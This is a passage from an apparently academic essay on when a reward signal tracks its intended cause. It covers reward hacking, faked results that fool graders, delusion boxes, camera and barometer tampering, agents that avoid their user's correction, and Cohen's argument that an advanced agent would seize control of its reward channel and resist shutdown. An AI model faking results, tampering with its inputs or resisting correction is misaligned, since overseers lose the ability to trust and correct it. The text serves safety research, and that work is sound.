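Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these tests on a reward signal, so the verdicts in the table are new and open to dispute. In related work, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) adapts Nozick's and Williamson's ideas to advice from language models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the term "epistemic luck" to AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly.

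A signal passes *bare causation* if the diamond's being safe tonight helped cause it, and *standard route* if it did so through the live camera. It passes *dependence* if, over a wide range of scenes, it would be 1 if the diamond were there and 0 if it weren't. This is a version of Lewis's condition for a signal with two values. *Sensitivity* requires only that the signal be 0 in the most similar situations in which the diamond is gone, and it holds the method fixed, as Nozick did.

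| Variant | Bare causation | Standard route | Dependence | Stepwise dependence | Sensitivity | Safety | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) live view | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | disputed |
| (b) AI's picture | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| (c) old picture | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | disputed | fail |
| (d) live view, picture ready | pass | pass | fail | pass | disputed | disputed | disputed |
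| (e) any bright object | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | disputed | fail |
| (f) heat probe | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | disputed |
| (g) diamond moved to match | fail | fail | fail | fail | disputed | pass | fail |

Dependence and stepwise dependence match intuition in all six clearer cases and differ only on (d). Every other test either gives a wrong result in at least one case or needs a further decision about how to apply it.

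### Verdicts on the clearer cases

Of the two simplest tests, bare causation is too permissive, because it accepts (e) even though a lamp would have earned the same reward. The standard route is too strict. It rejects (f), although the designers have only switched to a different instrument that works.

Although the diamond was in front of the camera when it took the old picture, (c) fails bare causation, because the reward is for keeping the diamond safe tonight and tonight's events had no effect on the picture. Lewis considered a similar case, in which a visual memory makes someone seem to see a scene from long ago, and argued that the past scene is not part of the scene now before their eyes.

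Strangely, the frozen screen in (c) can pass the safety test. If the vault is so strong that no theft could easily have succeeded, the diamond is there in every nearby situation where the signal is 1. Better locks could therefore change the verdict even though the screen still doesn't work. The verdict on (e) also depends on the surroundings, such as whether guards often leave torches on the pedestal.

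The signal in (g) clearly passes the safety test, because the AI always makes the diamond match the picture. Someone who knew this could rely on the screen. The reward isn't lucky, because the signal isn't correct by accident. But the reward isn't genuine either, because the diamond has no effect on the picture. The AI would still receive a 1 if it stopped moving the diamond, so training on this reward does nothing to maintain the habit that keeps the signal accurate.

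Whether (g) passes the sensitivity test depends on whether we allow backtracking, which lets us reason that if the diamond were gone, the picture must have shown an empty pedestal, so the signal would have been 0. Barrington argued that Nozick needs this kind of reasoning to explain how we know that thunder is coming. But if we allow it here, a stuck screen counts as tracking the diamond.

Sensitivity also accepts (e), because an ordinary thief would leave the pedestal bare and dark, and the signal would be 0. The test doesn't cover less likely thefts, such as one where the thief leaves a lamp behind. Proportionality does better by rejecting (e), because the object's brightness was enough for the reward and it didn't have to be a diamond.

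But the same reasoning threatens (a). The camera would have produced the same signal for a good fake, so the proportional cause of the reward seems to be something that *looks* like a diamond. A change to the reward program could also have produced a 1. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes the general problem. Sophie would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with electricity. The proportional cause of her peck then seems to be "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or electricity", which makes the redness too specific. Franklin-Hall (2016), who gave this example in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, concludes that the definition of proportionality, taken literally, doesn't settle whether to pick the general or the specific cause. On a stricter reading, she concludes, proportional causes are so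 general that they explain almost nothing.

*Part II* discusses several repairs. James Woodward suggests treating causes as separate if they work through distinct pathways and someone could change one without changing the other. This would separate the diamond from a change to the program, but not from a fake diamond, which sends light along the same path. Weslake's proposal is more useful here because it compares a cause only with alternatives that are serious possibilities. On this view, (a) passes in a vault where nobody would plant a fake, and fails in a vault where the AI might. We need a similar judgement about whatever could fool the heat probe in (f).

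Developers already train reward models to do something close to this. The method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) starts with features that ought to affect an answer's score. The researchers generate pairs of answers that differ mainly in one such feature, to teach the reward model to respond to it. They label other pairs as ties, to teach it to ignore differences that shouldn't matter. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has the same goal, but separates relevant from irrelevant information inside the model. When the researchers planted a misleading association with sycophantic phrasing in the training data, the model's average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. These results are encouraging, but a system trained against such a reward model may produce answers unlike any in the researchers' data.

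### The variant with a picture ready

In (d), the diamond caused the signal by the standard route, and the case raises the same dispute as the censor case. Le Catt's condition requires a gap between the point where the AI checks for a theft and the point where it would intervene. That gap exists if the AI watches the door and would have to put its picture in front of the lens, so there is stepwise dependence, as there was with the censor and the red apple. But if the AI runs the camera's software, checking for a theft and swapping in the picture could be parts of the same operation. The AI would then be like a censor built into the eye, and Le Catt offered no clear verdict on that case.

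Whether the signal is sensitive depends on whether we hold the method fixed and how we describe it. If the method is a live view of the pedestal, the signal is sensitive, because a live view of an empty pedestal would have scored 0. Nozick also held the method fixed in the case of the grandmother, whose family would have lied to her if her grandson had been ill. But the lie would have reached her by a different route from her eyesight, whereas the AI's picture would pass through the same lens, cable and program as the image of the diamond. If the method is just the program scoring whatever the camera shows, the signal is insensitive. The same choice also determines whether the signal is safe in cases where a theft could easily have succeeded.

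The right description depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the diamond is there tonight can reasonably hold the live view fixed, since a live view produced the signal. A designer training the AI can't, because the AI decides whether the camera gets a live view. It would switch to the picture exactly when the live view would lose it the reward.

The result of the proportionality test also depends on how strictly it is applied. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* discusses Suzy, who breaks a window with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw the rock if she doesn't. A throw by either child would have been enough, so on a strict view of proportionality Suzy's throw did not cause the window to break. McDonnell considers this a serious problem for the strict view, since nearly everyone agrees that her throw was a cause. In (d), on the strict view, the cause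 would be "the diamond or the AI's picture", although only the diamond produced the image.

But each step in Suzy's case can be proportional even if the whole chain isn't. McDonnell's earlier paper traced deviance to a disproportionate step, and by that standard (d) isn't deviant. Proportionality, like dependence, has an end-to-end version and a stepwise version, so it doesn't settle the dispute between Lewis and Le Catt.

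### A grader whose errors change

These verdicts concern one night, but training involves many attempts, so we also need to know how often the signal is wrong. *Part I* mentions a version of proportionality that uses probabilities. A cause is too specific to the extent that the effect is likely without it, and too general to the extent that the effect is unlikely with it. For a reward, the two numbers are

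ρ⁺ = P(reward | bad result)

ρ⁻ = P(no reward | good result)

Roush's tracking conditions limit the same two numbers, which engineers call a grader's *false positive rate* and *false negative rate*. In this version, proportionality and tracking are no longer competing tests.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, discusses what follows if a grader's errors depend only on whether the result is good. Let *g* be the proportion of results that are good. The average reward is then

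ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)*g*

As long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, the average reward rises and falls with *g*, so a noisy grader would still push the AI in the right direction. But this assumes the grader treats all bad results alike.

Suppose a grader passes 95% of good results, 2% of honest failures, and 90% of failures that the AI has faked to look like successes. At first the AI never fakes anything. Later, half of its attempts are fakes, while its honest attempts succeed as often as before.

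| Per 100 attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good results (rewarded) | 60 (57) | 30 (28.5) |
| Honest failures (rewarded) | 40 (0.8) | 20 (0.4) |
| Faked results (rewarded) | 0 (0) | 50 (45) |
| Total rewards | 57.8 | 73.9 |
| Share of rewards that are correct | 98.6% | 38.6% |

The grader treats each kind of result as it did before, but its false positive rate has risen from 2% to about 65% because the mix of failures has changed. The average reward has risen from 0.58 to 0.74, although the number of good results has halved. With the original error rates, the formula would have predicted a fall to 0.30. *Part I* notes that the two probabilities can be combined into a correlation coefficient between reward and result, which here drops from 0.92 to 0.31.

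It is easy to see why training would cause such a shift. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, so on average it earns

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.578

A fake earns 0.90 on average, and honest attempts would have to succeed almost 95% of the time to earn as much. On harder tasks, faking has a larger advantage. If honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time, they earn about 0.30, which is less than fakes would earn even if the grader caught half of them. Early checks would give little warning, because if the AI faked one attempt in a thousand, about 98.5% of its rewards would still be correct.

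Measured figures can be much less dramatic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on programming tasks with a leaky set of tests and with a stricter one. With the leaky tests, 8.82% of rewarded attempts were false positives. On closer inspection, about 48% of these (uncertainty range 36% to 61%) contained wrong code. For the rest, the researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as a defective strict test or a timeout. Training with the leaky tests also gave a reward 8.37 percentage points higher. These false positives arose naturally, so the figures don't measure how bad the problem gets once a system has learned to fake.

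The difference between honest and faked failures also matters to people who maintain tests for AI agents. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had seen the first six characters of the correct answer and tuned its output to fit them. It counts this as reward hacking. Another agent passed although it stated facts that were missing from the material it had retrieved. Here the researchers were in effect judging the causal route to the reward. They call the pass unearned but not hacking, because they had no evidence that the agent was targeting a known weakness in the grading or that the invented facts had caused the pass.

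### Exceptions under training

Lewis allowed exceptions to his condition, such as the blinding laser and the black cat that replaces every Martian. He could do so safely because scenes don't normally change in response to the gaps in someone's eyesight. If Martians are rare, they stay rare however badly the person sees them.

The same tolerance is dangerous in a reward signal. The AI's behaviour helps determine which results the grader judges, and training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. An exception that lets a bad result earn a reward can therefore become common through training. The comparison with Lewis seems to be new, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) already makes the underlying point about training, and argues that it is misleading to blame the model. When a model exploits a flaw, its trainers strengthen the behaviour, and so teach it the opposite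 of what they want.

Not every exception is dangerous in this way. The laser prevents a correct experience, like a grader that gives no reward for some kind of good result. Training leads the AI away from such results, so it may lose good solutions, but false rewards don't multiply. The black cat is more like a reward for a bad result, which training teaches the AI to produce more often.

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal link "sensitive" if it would easily break in different circumstances, which is not what the word means in the theory of knowledge. He argues that with ordinary causes, we care mostly about whether the cause would still bring about the effect in other circumstances, and less about whether the effect would still be absent without the cause. For a reward used in training, these priorities should be reversed. A safe diamond that sometimes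 earns nothing is a nuisance, but it is much worse if the AI can find a situation in which a missing diamond earns a 1.

The argument has limits. Training can strengthen only what the AI sometimes does, so an exception it never discovers will stay harmless. A more capable AI also has less need to fake results, but may be better at faking them. *Honesty Is a Race* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Pan and colleagues that when a reward is flawed, exploitation of the flaw can increase abruptly as a system becomes more capable.

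This suggests a way to decide which situations are "near" when we apply safety or sensitivity to a reward. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* points out that Nozick, Williamson and Lewis did not define closeness precisely. In training, a bad result should count as near if the AI could produce it and would get more reward that way than by honest work, however rarely it has happened so far. By this standard, the theft in (d) is near as soon as thieves have a real chance of success, because the AI has already prepared the picture that would change its reward from 0 to 1.

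## Causal diagrams of the reward process

To judge which bad results are near in this sense, designers need to know which routes lead to reward and which of those an agent would gain by taking. Researchers have studied this mathematically, first with idealised agents that can control their own senses and later with diagrams that show each route as a chain of arrows.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a *delusion box*, a device between an agent and its environment that lets the agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. If the environment sends the observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*), where *d* is a function the agent chooses. At first, *d* leaves everything unchanged. The guard AI's picture of the diamond is a crude delusion box with only one setting.

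They asked which of four ideal agents would use the box. A reinforcement learning agent would, because its reward is part of what it observes, so it can set *d* to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. It doesn't even need to be sure that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to there being a box, and *r* the average reward it expects if there is one and it doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes that honest work would earn the maximum if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

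*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

A goal-seeking agent would use the box too, because it judges success by its observations, and the box can supply the right ones sooner than doing the task would. An agent that values correct predictions would use it to give itself observations that are easy to predict. Only an agent that values learning about its environment would mostly leave the box alone, since it can't learn much from observations it produced itself. That is little help to the vault's owners, who want an agent that values keeping the diamond safe.

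### A corrupted reward channel

The delusion box is under the agent's control, but a reward can also go wrong by accident. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave one model for both kinds of failure. Each state of the world has a true reward, and a corruption function *C* turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward in state *s* = *C*ₛ(true reward in state *s*)

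In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, the corruption function *C* turns every true reward into 1, while in a state without corruption it leaves the true reward unchanged.

The paper proves that, without further assumptions, even a clever agent can't work out which of its rewards are corrupt. The proof uses the agent's *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best strategy would have. Any world has a mirror world in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes to hide the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way.

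Suppose that over *t* steps in the original world, the agent collects a true reward of *G*, while the best strategy would collect *M* and the worst *m*. In the mirror world the agent collects *t* − *G*, and the best strategy there would collect *t* − *m*. Its regrets are

original world: *M* − *G*

mirror world: (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m*

These add up to *M* − *m*, the regret of the worst possible strategy. So in at least one of the two worlds, the agent's regret is at least half of that maximum. Even if the robot suspects that the shower's reward is fake, it cannot rule out that the shower's reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is fake.

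Like the sceptic's argument about the brain in a tank, this one depends on allowing every possibility. But an agent can do badly even under fairly generous assumptions. Suppose the designers have made some states safe, only a few of the others are corrupt, and good results are plentiful. Everitt and colleagues show that in some such worlds, an agent's long-run regret is still 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. This applies even to an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward, because it ends up preferring whichever state looks best on that evidence, and that state may be corrupt.

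The agent observes each state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other reading against which to check the shower's high reward. The paper's remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose a robot has two rooms, at most one of which corrupts its readings. It observes a reward of 0 for the kitchen while in the kitchen, and a reward of 1 for the bathroom while in the bathroom. Both readings could be right, or the bathroom could be corrupt and have a true reward of 0, or the kitchen could be corrupt and have a true reward of 1. Now suppose the robot can ask about both rooms from either one, and gets the same two answers each time. If either answer were wrong, both rooms would have to be corrupt, but at most one is, so the robot can trust both answers.

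More generally, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can get information about from more than 2*q* states, because most of that information must be right. A single state that the designers know is uncorrupted would also be enough. In practice, the information could come from a person's behaviour, occasional careful human evaluation, or even stories, which can describe situations the agent isn't in.

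Decoupling works best when the corruption depends on where the agent is, as with a wet sensor. A person who always misjudges the same kind of result will misjudge it from every room, so the wrong reports will outnumber the correct ones or be the only ones. The limit *q* also has to hold whatever the agent does, and a guard AI that can fool one camera may be able to fool five.

### Reading an incentive off a graph

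Causal influence diagrams show which steps an agent would have to take to reach an undeserved reward, which neither of the previous models shows. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

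In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise the reward it observes. In the diagram, changing *X* can be an instrumental goal only if *X* lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. This quick test can rule a goal out, but it can't prove that the agent has one, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

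Their gridworld of rocks and diamonds shows how this works. In the version with tampering, the reward depends on two adjustable parameters:

reward = *θ*_D × (diamonds in the goal area) + *θ*_R × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want *θ*_D = 1 and *θ*_R = −1, but by mistake the program starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the square where its user stands, the user corrects both parameters. Two other squares flip a parameter between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on them. The agent's action can now affect its reward through the parameters as well as through the positions of the rocks and diamonds. An ordinary agent that plans perfectly will use both paths, setting each parameter to 1 and then collecting rocks and diamonds.

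The arrows don't show that anything is wrong with the path through the parameters, because the user's correction also changes the parameters, and the designers want that. To call the agent's behaviour tampering, the designers also have to say which squares represent the reward function and under what conditions they expect it to become correct. Here, the conditions are that the agent doesn't avoid the user or step on the parameter squares.

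The same test applies to human raters. Ward and colleagues consider giving the rater a second AI as an adviser, which points out mistakes in a convincing summary or warns of attempts at manipulation. This may make the rater harder to fool, but the system's behaviour still affects its reward through the rater's judgement, so the system still has an incentive to influence that judgement. Its behaviour now also affects its reward through the adviser, which gives it an incentive to deceive the adviser too.

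### Keeping the reward function out of reach

To remove an incentive from the diagram, designers must change the agent's objective so that the unwanted path disappears. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early way of doing this for programs that could rewrite their own code. The agent scores imagined futures with its current reward function, even if it expects to have a different one by then. If *S*ₜ is the state at time *t* and *θ*ₜ the reward parameters at that time, an agent planning at time *k* maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; *θ*ₖ) instead of the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; *θ*ₜ). Setting both parameters to 1 tomorrow therefore doesn't raise the agent's score, because the score is calculated with today's parameters.

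But a longer path remains. Tomorrow's parameters will affect what the agent does tomorrow, and so where the rocks end up, and today's function cares about that. An agent that takes this into account will protect its current function from everyone, including its user. Everitt and colleagues remove this path as well by having the agent plan as though today's function would also guide all its later actions. They compare these designs with two others on the gridworld:

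| Agent | What it maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | rewards as the program will compute them | sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything |
| Current function, expecting its aims to change | future states scored by today's function | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring future changes | the same, as if today's function would always guide it | accepts the user's correction and collects diamonds |
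| Direct learner | the intended function, with the user's correction as evidence about it | visits the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | the function that would have resulted from a harmless policy | predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

The direct learner treats the intended function as a fact it can learn about but not change. The counterfactual agent estimates what the parameters would have become if it had followed a safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Both agents benefit from changing the user's feedback only if doing so gives them more information about what to aim at. Seeking this information is usually welcome, but an agent might do so by forcefully interrogating its user.

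The direct learner's designers must also tell it how likely a user would be to give each kind of feedback for each possible intention. If they get this wrong, the learner may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent avoids this problem, but it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed the safe policy.

All these results depend on the absence of certain arrows from the diagrams. For example, they assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption would fail if other people could inspect the function, because the agent might then change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues consider this a real way for a design to fail, and one that would be easy to miss without drawing the diagram.

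### Tampering with what the program sees

None of these designs would stop the guard AI from putting a picture in front of the camera. The reward program is the same as before and still gives a 1 for an image of a diamond. To model this, Everitt and colleagues let the gridworld agent and its reward program see only four nearby squares. By stepping on a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens, which then follows it around. It earns the most by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The path now runs

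action → relation between world and image → image → reward

When an agent puts a picture in front of its camera, the camera still works, but the agent has changed the relation between the image and the features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. The relation also changes harmlessly when the agent turns its head. The paper therefore counts a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range that the designers intended.

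One remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and seen so far. In the gridworld, the program could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, goes right, and then stops. This proves that a reward function without the problem exists, but designers who knew the right moves could simply program the agent to make them.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard suggested a more practical remedy, basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what the camera shows. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its own lens can still predict what it would see if it removed them, so it has reason to keep track of the real ones in its model of the world. The guard AI would earn nothing for its picture if it believed the diamond was gone.

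But the reward program then has to read the agent's beliefs, and their format can change. If one version of the agent writes 90% confidence that the diamond is safe as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version writes it as (0.1, 0.9), the same program would start to reward theft. The beliefs also need to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair reply about gross errors but less convincing about small ones, because a guard AI could be excellent at its job and still be wrong about an important fake diamond.

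### Counting only the permitted paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the most direct formal answer to which causal paths count. It proposes crediting the agent only for the effects of its actions along paths that the designers permit, instead of trying to make the reward right in every situation.

They start with parts of the world they call *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what these parts ought to be like and that trying to influence them could easily do harm. People's political beliefs are delicate. So is the program that computes a reward, since once an agent has altered it, the altered program can no longer penalize the agent for doing so.

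Let *Z* be the delicate part and *a* an action the agent is considering. The designers also choose a default action, *ā*, such as doing nothing. The *path-specific objective* then scores *a* by the reward that would result if the agent did *a*, but *Z* went as it would have gone under *ā*:

score of *a* = *U*(*a*, *Z*_*ā*)

where *U* is the total reward. In the diagram, this amounts to cutting every path from the action to *Z*. The agent can still affect *Z*, but it gets no credit for any reward that it gains by doing so.

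In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but the agent must push a person off the path and into the river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. When the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the new agent scores the short way as if the person were still on the path. That score is 0, so the agent goes the long way.

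If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short way, because it responds to changes in *Z* without trying to cause them. The researchers tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. The new agent averaged 0.9 and an ordinary agent averaged −1 when the researchers subtracted 11 for every barge, a penalty hidden from both agents.

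The same method could apply to the vault if we treat whatever is in front of the lens as delicate and take a clear lens as the default. Suppose the AI keeps the diamond safe on 70% of nights. An ordinary reward gives it an average of 0.7 without a spare picture and 1 with one. A path-specific objective gives it 0.7 either way, because on nights when the diamond is gone it gets the score that a clear view of the empty pedestal would have produced. In variant (d), where the picture is ready but unused, the score then meets even Lewis's strict condition, because it would have been 0 if the diamond had gone. Nozick did something similar when he held a person's method fixed.

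Someone has to work out what a clear lens would have shown, which is difficult outside a simulation. The designers can look it up in a simulation, but in a real vault they would have to find out whether the diamond was there, which is what the camera was meant to show. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a general version of this problem. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure a path-specific effect without further assumptions, because the effect combines two histories that never occur together, one in which the agent acted and one in which *Z* developed as if the agent hadn't.

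Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee a good result. One test of the method used a simulated service that recommends ten types of article to ten types of user and earns a reward for each click. Users gradually become more interested in whatever the service shows them, so an ordinary system can earn more reward by making their tastes more predictable. When users' preferences were treated as the delicate part, they changed more slowly than under the ordinary system, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But the preferences still changed, and they changed somewhat even when the articles were random. The method therefore needs the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that an agent with no interest in influencing it is unlikely to damage it by accident.

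Ward and colleagues compare this approach with *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for changing people's preferences at all. The penalty gives the agent a reason to stop people from developing new interests, since any change might reduce its reward. A path-specific objective gives the agent no reason to cause or prevent such changes. But it also gives the agent no reason to break up an echo chamber that forms by itself.

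Many of the earlier designs are special cases of this approach. Scoring the future with today's reward function holds the delicate part at its present value, and the counterfactual agent sets it to the value it would have had under a safe policy. All of them are limited by their reliance on designers to draw the graph, choose the default, and decide which arrows to cut. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision, and add that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into nodes. Designers can use the mathematics to enforce a judgement about which route is legitimate, but they can't derive that judgement from it, just as they couldn't derive one from neurophysiology in Keil's argument.

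### Domes over the barometers

Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading*, objects that definitions based on a causal diagram cover only the violations that someone thought to draw. He tests the concept of wireheading on an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure. The table gives his verdicts on actions the AI might take. The last column shows what would happen to the reward if atmospheric pressure changed after the action, a test loosely based on the 2021 definition of input tampering.

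| What the AI does | Is it wireheading? | Would the reward still follow the atmosphere? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its internal reward counter | yes | no |
| Threatens the people who decide its reward | yes | no |
| Takes over the world's barometers and makes them read high | yes | no |
| Builds a small dome over each barometer and pumps in air | yes | no |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | no, though it is a disaster | yes |
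| Builds a dome around the planet and pumps in air | no | yes |

Armstrong concludes that an agent wireheads if, instead of pursuing the goal, it manipulates a *narrow measurement channel* that is meant to measure the goal but stops doing so once manipulated. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures. Changing the air around a barometer affects only a tiny part of the atmosphere, whereas adding carbon dioxide changes the whole atmosphere.

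Narrowness also depends on how rich the goal is. Armstrong considers an AI that played a boat-racing game by circling forever and hitting the same targets, which earned points without finishing the race. He thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because the game contains little besides steering and hitting targets. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an AI did something similar in a game about running a city.

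In a comment on the post, Everitt says he now prefers to avoid the word and use the terms "reward gaming" and "reward tampering" instead. In his terms, Armstrong's definition means tampering with the measurement of the goal. Another commenter asks why the distinction matters if the AI fails at its task either way. The reply is that different failures may need different remedies, and the designs above support this. A path-specific objective could give the AI no credit for interfering with the barometers, but it would not address the carbon dioxide, which reaches the barometers by the permitted path.

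Even for the domes, the designers would have to cut the arrow from the AI's action to the air around the barometers but keep the one from the atmosphere to that air, because the barometers work only if the atmosphere affects it. That is easy enough for a dome a metre wide. It is harder for one that covers a city, where the air around the barometer is also part of the atmosphere that people breathe.

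Armstrong uses such domes to show that the concept of wireheading must have borderline cases. If the small domes grow and merge until they enclose the planet, clear wireheading gradually turns into something that clearly isn't wireheading. One commenter objects that this series would never arise, because no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. An AI that aims at high barometer readings would build small domes, and one that aims at high pressure everywhere would build a single large one.

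This is a good point about which goals an AI is likely to have, but designers could create the middle cases themselves. If they sent inspectors to check the pressure within ten kilometres of each barometer, an AI trained on the inspectors' reports would have a reason to build domes covering that area. The test in the table would then give a matter of degree, because the reward would track the pressure in only part of the atmosphere. Whether that part is big enough depends on what the designers wanted. Domes over every city might be fine if the aim was comfortable weather for people, but not if it was to help crops.

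### The world or the signal

So far the question has been which path the designers regard as legitimate. An agent that learns from reward has to answer a similar question for itself. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes designers who want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The apricot is out in the world, but the agent receives only a video of the room and a signal from someone pressing a button.

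Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably resolve this in favour of the signal. To set aside the problem of measuring what we want, they suppose that a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that states perfectly how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can then form two hypotheses:

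- *Distal*: my reward is the number on the box.
- *Proximal*: my reward is the number that the camera sees.

The terms come from a debate in philosophy about why a mental state represents a distant object and not some nearer link in the chain that leads to it. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every past reward equally well. The evidence therefore leaves their relative probability where it started:

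P(distal | data) ÷ P(proximal | data) = P(distal) ÷ P(proximal)

The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will be the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No result could refute the proximal hypothesis this way, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version of Cohen and Hutter's argument, argues that the agent would then try to make sure the camera sees a 1 forever. More energy could always help protect the camera a little better, so the agent would compete with us for all of it.

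In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out what the argument assumes:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands that information can be valuable.
3. It doesn't start out with a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis.
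4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. It is possible for the agent to gain lasting control of the signal.

A rough calculation shows how the assumptions about planning and cost work together. Suppose an agent gives the proximal hypothesis a 1% chance, earns a reward of 0.6 a day from honest work, and could earn 1 a day by controlling the camera. Over 10,000 days, control would add 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000, so a 1% chance of it is worth 40, while a day spent on the test gives up at most 0.6. If the agent cares only about the next five days, the same chance is worth 0.02 and the test isn't worthwhile. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents as one possible solution. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that breaks the assumption about planning, but he thinks ordinary progress is unlikely to produce one by accident.

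The assumption about bias is the most doubtful, and Cohen agrees that it depends on the task. For a chess program, the hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on some planet is simulating chess and could be interfered with, so the program would not spend time on the second. But an agent that works in the real world already has to model cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

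The interviewers suggest covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis can be adapted. If the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the agent can suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. But each change makes the hypothesis more complicated, and he is open to the idea that enough changes might lead an agent to dismiss it.

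One interviewer also asks why the agent would stop at the camera when it could change the number in its own memory. Cohen answers that people would soon shut down an agent that did only this, so it would need to take control anyway. The interviewer isn't convinced, because changing a line of code seems much easier than taking over the world and so might come first.

A deeper objection to the step from the paper to the takeover is that the experiment shows that the camera determines the number the agent receives, but not that the agent should aim at this number. An agent that already cared about the box would have expected the same result, and would learn from it only that paper can fool cameras. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that tries to maximise whatever its reward turns out to be, and Turner denies that training by reward usually produces such agents. If he is right, the data are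 still ambiguous, but training determines what the agent cares about without the agent running any experiment. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether that is the box or the number.

Later formal work supports the assumption that capable agents will understand where their reward comes from. *General agents need world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. If the environment includes the camera, then a guard AI that is good at many tasks in the vault can probably predict what a picture in front of the lens would do. The result is also encouraging for Hibbard's proposal, which needs an accurate model to base rewards on. However, the theorem assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely,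 and the camera can't observe a diamond hidden behind a picture. Also, a model that includes both the diamond and the camera doesn't determine which of them the agent will try to control.

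## Checking whether a signal appears for its normal reason

Designers who use a causal diagram must decide in advance which routes to a reward are legitimate. In 2022 Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed learning this from examples instead. The designers collect cases in which they trust that the diamond was safe and nobody had tampered with the camera, and find out what made the diamond appear on screen in those cases. They then check whether the diamond appears for the same reason in a new case.

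### Explaining a prediction

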